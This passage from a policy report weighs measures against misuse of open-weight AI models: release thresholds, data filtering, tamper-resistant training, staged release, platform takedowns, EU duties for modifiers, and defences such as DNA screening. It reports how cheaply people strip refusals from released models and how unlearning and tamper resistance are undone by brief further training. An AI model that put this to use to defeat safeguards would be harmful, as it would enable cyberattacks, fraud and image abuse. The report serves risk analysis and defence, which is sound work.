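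A bigger problem is that the calculation doesn't set a capability limit for release. The paper's main test is the 32-step simulated attack, which Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts and Mythos Preview completed six times in ten. For a model that never completed it, the paper's estimate of total harm is still $49.9 billion, because the harm from low-skill crime doesn't depend on the test result. On these assumptions, no score would be low enough to justify publishing the weights.

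The paper therefore justifies its proposed limit separately. A model reaches the limit, and needs stronger safeguards, when it completes the whole attack at least once on a fixed computing budget. No model did this before 2026. Kimi K3's one success would count if the testers used the same budget. The limit also has to fix the number of attempts, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts but a 92% chance in 50.

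The paper proposes no working limit for biological weapons. No existing test covers every stage of an attack, and there have been too few real attacks to check an estimate against. Righetti's model shows that an analyst can still produce a numerical estimate, but it doesn't show that a regulator could enforce a limit based on one.

### Can training lower the ceiling?

A developer could try to make a dangerous model less dangerous before release instead of withholding it. Removing hazardous material from the training data can limit what attackers can do with the model if they lack the resources to put the knowledge back. Casper and colleagues conclude from recent experiments that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering. It doesn't give lasting protection against general behaviour such as toxicity, or against knowledge of narrower topics.

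Filtering also has drawbacks. One efficient method discarded many harmless documents. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. Nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters, or how often a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless text. An attacker can also give the model the missing documents, so filtering limits experts less than people who don't know what to look for.

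Tamper-resistant training, which tries to make safeguards survive further training, has done worse. Researchers often report that their methods withstand thousands of examples of hostile training, but Casper and colleagues report that the best lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues add that "unlearning", which is meant to erase dangerous knowledge, has tended to hide it instead, and that training on as few as ten unrelated examples has restored it.

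Tamper resistance makes an attack harder but doesn't limit what a successful attack can achieve, and one skilled modifier can spare everyone else the work by publishing a derivative. Tamper resistance could still help if it deterred nearly all skilled modifiers. Suppose that each of 500 skilled modifiers independently has a 1% chance of publishing a dangerous derivative. The chance that at least one does is then 99%. If tamper resistance cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the combined chance would fall to 39%. But a safeguard that somebody can defeat for tens of dollars is unlikely to deter nine in ten modifiers.

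### Releasing in stages

Z.ai tried a different precaution with GLM-5.3, announcing on August 14, 2026 that it would delay the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios. During the delay, selected security companies tested the model in controlled settings while Z.ai strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights.

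The two-week delay gave defenders a head start. Z.ai says its models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and any that programmers repaired before the release were no longer useful to attackers. But if programmers repair such flaws at a steady rate over 90 days, they fix only about 16% in two weeks, and users still have to install the repairs.

Staged release therefore reduces risk mainly through what the developer learns, and that helps only if a bad result would stop the next stage. A delay that ends when the model passes a stated test is safer than one that ends on a fixed date. The framework treats GLM-5.3 as an example of staging, but Z.ai, which developed the model, co-wrote the framework, so this is not an independent endorsement.

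Developers can also withhold part of a model. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model and offers them only to selected research institutions in China. Researchers have separated abilities into removable modules during training, but only in small models. Developers could also publish most of a model and run the rest on their own servers, but this slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small.

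### What governments require

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on communications policy, recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks, compare them with those of closed models and other technology, and be ready to act.

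US policy in 2026 is still permissive. In August the White House gave companies a framework for voluntary government testing before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and leaves out American open-weight ones, though officials could review those later if their abilities jumped. Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Later that month the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

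The exemption is reasonable only while American open-weight models remain well behind the closed ones. If the two were equally capable, testing before release would matter more for the open model, because its developer couldn't recall the weights if a problem were discovered later. The government's assessment of GLM-5.2 came 22 days after Z.ai published the weights.

The European Union requires more, according to Tse and colleagues. Developers of open models with "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable general-purpose models, must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Anyone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks takes on a developer's duties. Companies that sell derivatives may comply, but the rule will be hard to enforce against anonymous hobbyists.

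China hasn't settled its position on open-weight models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi Jinping called for openness as well as security and control in a July speech. Earlier that month, The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) that officials had discussed limits on foreign access with companies including Alibaba and Z.ai. Some developers have acted before the government has. Around the start of December, DeepSeek published a policy that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

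## Limiting harm once copies are in circulation

After people have copied a model's weights, platforms and governments can still make the copies harder to find, harder to use, or less useful for crime. Hiding copies achieves almost nothing under the worst-actor framing, because the most capable attacker needs only one and probably has it already, but it could prevent a lot of harm under the population framing if many potential misusers give up when a model takes more effort to get. Measures that block the attack itself, such as repairing the software flaw an attacker needs, are useful under both framings.

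### Removing models from a hosting platform

Hugging Face bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as well as content that attempts to generate malicious code (ConductAtlas, *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*). A model that has lost its refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of this, so it's unclear whether the ban covers most safeguard-removed models. The platform can delete content and suspend accounts (ConductAtlas, *Hugging Face Content Policy*). When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face also considers milder steps, such as showing it less prominently, asking the uploader to make it private, or restricting who can download it.

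Enforcement has been uneven. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as lacking safeguards. In early October, it removed a derivative of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. A month later, the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 derivative without refusals, which people could download after accepting conditions. Other accounts were still marketing models for attacks, and the makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it removed the first model and left the others.

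Uploaders can easily evade a rule based on a model's stated purpose by renaming the model. They also break clear rules openly. Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without consent, but Transformer found dozens of models there with explicit file names, made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities.

10a Labs describes a much larger removal. One of the three accounts that made over half of all repackaged copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the survey ended, along with its 936 copies, about 11% of the total. 10a Labs says these models persist as copies elsewhere, which is plausible because the account only converted other people's models, and the originals had their own pages. But 10a Labs doesn't report checking how many of the 936 are still available, or say whether the platform or the account's owner removed them. A researcher could spend a few days searching for equivalents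 of 100 of them to estimate how many are still available.

Simple arithmetic shows why removal so often fails. Suppose three accounts each host a copy of the same model, and the platform has a 50% chance of removing each copy, independently of the others. The model disappears only if all three copies do. With *k* copies and a chance *r* of removing each, the chance that at least one survives is

$$S = 1 - r^k$$

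which is 87.5% here. Raising *r* to 90% lowers it to 27%. If the model has ten copies, as a popular one easily might, it survives 65% of the time even at 90%.

The platform would do better to make one decision about all the copies together. At the original 50%, a model with three copies would then survive only half the time. Identical files are easy to group because a platform can compare their digital fingerprints, short codes computed from a file's contents. A repackaged copy has a different fingerprint, so the platform would need reliable records of which models are related, or a test of how each one behaves.

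The formula also ignores copies kept elsewhere. PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, describes a members-only file-sharing archive that gives members four times the usual credit for storing a model's last remaining copy. The archive had only 33 entries at the end of November, 23 of them models with their safeguards removed. So far it is only a precaution, since all 30 source repositories were still on Hugging Face the next day.

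### Whether inconvenience deters casual users

The worst-actor prediction about removal looks right, because a determined attacker will find a copy or make one. The population prediction is harder to check. Alan Woodward, a security researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker, points out that criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the result to everyone is different.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the platform Civitai banned models that depict real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that volunteers saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) treats this as a case of harmful models moving elsewhere instead of disappearing.

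However, 404 Media reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models, so only about a tenth had reappeared on Hugging Face by July. More may have appeared later or on other sites. The volunteers may have saved the most popular models first, in which case the saved models could account for much more than a tenth of the deleted models' total use.

The models that did reappear were harder to find. Uploaders gave them names like "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name returned nothing, and users had to know about a separate index site where they could look up models by their fingerprints. The reporter found them using a researchers' list of deleted models. Hugging Face could have checked its own files against the same list, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites reporting that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated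 removal requests.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people used these models before and after the ban, which is the most important number. Kamachee and colleagues argue that inconvenience reduces harm even when it can't prevent it, and they offer suggestive evidence from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its developer filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2. Civitai lists only 186 sexually explicit derivatives of that version, compared with 37,075 of version 1. Modifiers could have trained the missing ability back in, but few did. However, they could also keep using version 1, so the figures show that people choose the easiest model, but not whether they would have stopped if every model had been inconvenient.

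Righetti assumes that half of would-be lone bioterrorists drop out each time the required effort doubles. If the same were true of 10,000 casual misusers of a model, and removal made a working copy take four times the effort to get, about 2,500 would carry on. An expert team would hardly notice the extra effort. The real drop-out rate could be very different for something that takes an evening instead of months. If somebody sells access to the model through a website, most of the inconvenience disappears.

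Platforms can also make risky models less convenient to find or use without deleting them. Hugging Face says it may make a risky model less visible in places such as its trending list. Yet one version of the list on its *Models* page included two derivatives labelled "uncensored", each with around two million downloads. Hugging Face may not have considered either of them high risk. Still, a place on the front page probably makes some difference, since applications built on models with their safeguards removed multiplied once developers could install one of these models with a single command.

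### Acting against abusive applications

Many people who misuse a model never handle its weights, because they use an application that someone else set up. Hugging Face hosts such applications, which it calls Spaces. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools tested by AI Forensics undressed a woman on request.

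A platform that runs an application can screen requests or switch the application off for everyone. People can still download the underlying model, but they then need suitable hardware and patience to use it. Closing an application should therefore deter more casual users than deleting a model file would. According to Stan, in July 2026 the European Union was close to banning apps that digitally undress people, and AI Forensics warned that a ban aimed at apps would miss tools like these.

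GitHub, where 10a Labs found 411 applications that it classed as malicious, bans projects designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, and considers how a project is configured and marketed. It allows hacking tools that have both good and bad uses, and restricts them only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. This distinction makes sense because security teams need many of the same tools as intruders, while an application that edits photos of strangers to make them appear naked has almost no harmless use.

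Closing one site may not reduce total deepfake activity. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later, one of the largest deepfake pornography sites shut down. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured what happened on three other sites. They predicted activity in each site's deepfake section from a weighted mix of its other pornography sections, whose combined activity had followed a similar path before April.

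Activity rose above the prediction on all three sites. One site's deepfake section had 737 more posts a week than expected, and a section for AI-generated images on another had 103 more. A request board on the anonymous forum 4chan had about 3,300 more. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for fake sexual images, mostly of private individuals such as classmates and colleagues. Two other sections showed no significant change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity between sites.

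Displacement probably explains only part of the increase. The closed site had 48,734 posts over seven years, or about 134 a week, so its users could hardly have added 737 a week to one other site unless they became much more active. Activity on the other site also started to rise in March, before either event. Better image generators would increase deepfake posts without affecting ordinary pornography, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the closure's. The study is good evidence that no visible decline followed, but weak evidence that the law or the closure made things worse.

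The study also can't show what an enforced law would do. The researchers found no sign that the three sites were taking images down, and the Act gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a removal process, more than seven months after the data end.

### The EU's rule for modifiers

Regulators can also make modifiers legally responsible for what they publish. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the market is its "provider" and has duties such as documenting the model. Someone who changes the model significantly becomes a provider too. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission proposed treating a change as significant if it used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. If modifiers can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the guidelines use fixed thresholds instead. The Commission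 acknowledged that few modifications at the time would meet the test.

The removal of safeguards from a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which Lermen and colleagues did in 2023 for less than $200, shows how far below the threshold such work falls. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight for each fragment of text. Meta trained that generation of Llama on about 2 trillion fragments, so the original took roughly

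$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations}$$

and a third of that is 2.8 × 10²³. At $2 an hour, $200 rents one AI chip for 100 hours. If the chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is generous, it completes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ in that time. This is about 2,000 times too little to make the modifier a provider. Reaching the threshold would cost nearly $400,000. Modifiers who change the weights directly, or merge two models, do even less training.

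A well-funded attacker could cross the threshold of a third of the original training compute. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours. A third of that would cost about $1.4 million at the same price per chip-hour, which the attacker in OpenAI's worst-case test could afford. But someone who spends that much to make a model more dangerous is unlikely to send EU regulators the required documentation. The Act applies to models that people supply in the course of a commercial activity, so it probably leaves out many hobbyists, however much they spend.

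In practice, the rule mainly affects companies that retrain large models and sell the result. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because a limit low enough to include a $200 job would also include a large share of the people behind more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives, nearly all of whom are doing something harmless. The amount of computing is a poor guide to danger, because removing refusals is among the modifications that need the least. A rule based on how a derivative behaves would target harmful models more accurately, but it would be no easier to enforce against anonymous uploaders.

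### Defences outside the model

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses, and however the attacker got it. They target something else that the attack requires.

Many companies that make DNA to order check who the customer is and compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms, but these checks have gaps. In a 2023 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them filled the order. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening software often missed toxins that AI had redesigned. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

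Righetti's model of lone bioterrorists can show whom better screening would stop. Screening lowers operational success, the share of people with the laboratory skills who also get past real-world obstacles. Suppose it lowers this share by 80% for people without a biology doctorate, but by only 20% for people with one, who know more ways around it. The yearly chance of an epidemic then falls from 0.17% to 0.11% without AI help, and from 1.4% to 0.42% with it.

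| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.12% → 0.10% | 0.24% → 0.19% |
| Everyone else | 0.05% → 0.01% | 1.13% → 0.23% |
| Total | 0.17% → 0.11% | 1.4% → 0.42% |

The same screening removes 38% of the risk in the first case and 70% in the second, because AI shifts the risk towards novices, whom screening is best at stopping. An analyst who considered only the most capable attacker would see a 20% reduction in both cases and undervalue screening. The rates used here, 80% for novices and 20% for the most capable attackers, are guesses. The real effect also depends on how many suppliers screen, because attackers can look for one that doesn't.

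Software repairs protect people in a similar way. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 could write working attack code for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. If attempts were independent, ten would give an attacker a 72% chance of at least one success. But developers have usually repaired a known flaw, and the attack then fails against anyone who has installed the repair.

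A repair protects only the users who install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Suppose that every 30 days, half of the users who still lack a repair install it. If attackers need 30 days to turn a published repair into an attack, half of users are still exposed when they finish. If AI cuts that time to three days, 93% are still exposed. Prompt updates therefore become more valuable as models improve, but also harder to deliver in time. Updates also do nothing against a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and a state is more likely to know of such a flaw than a petty criminal is.

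For fraud, the equivalent defence is a bank's check on suspicious payments. Image abuse has no such defence, because somebody who makes a fake nude of a classmate needs only a photograph and a computer, and no supplier or bank has a chance to intervene. Platforms, schools and the police are left to limit the harm, so lax enforcement by hosting platforms matters more for image abuse than for biological attacks.

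### Comparing the measures

The effects in this table are rough judgements, based on the assumption that those responsible apply each measure with reasonable effort. The record on Hugging Face shows that this is not a safe assumption.

| Measure | Effect on the most capable actor | Effect on the wider population | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting models from a platform | Almost none | Small to moderate, depending on how hard copies become to find | Weak: re-uploads are well documented, but nobody has counted users before and after |
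| Making models less visible or restricting downloads | Almost none | Possibly moderate | Weak: inferred from people's preference for convenient models |
| Closing abusive applications | Almost none | Potentially large for image abuse if the major platforms all act; small if one site closes | Moderate for single closures, weak for wider enforcement |
| EU duties for modifiers | Almost none | Some for companies, very little for hobbyists | Moderate: the costs are clear, but there is little record of enforcement |
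| DNA-synthesis screening | Small to moderate | Large if nearly all suppliers take part | Moderate: tests of orders and software, but no data on real attackers |
| Repairing software | Large for known flaws, none for secret ones | Large for people who install updates promptly | Strong for known flaws |
| Bank checks on payments | None if the attacker doesn't want money | Large for fraud | Moderate: sound reasoning and older data on bank fraud |
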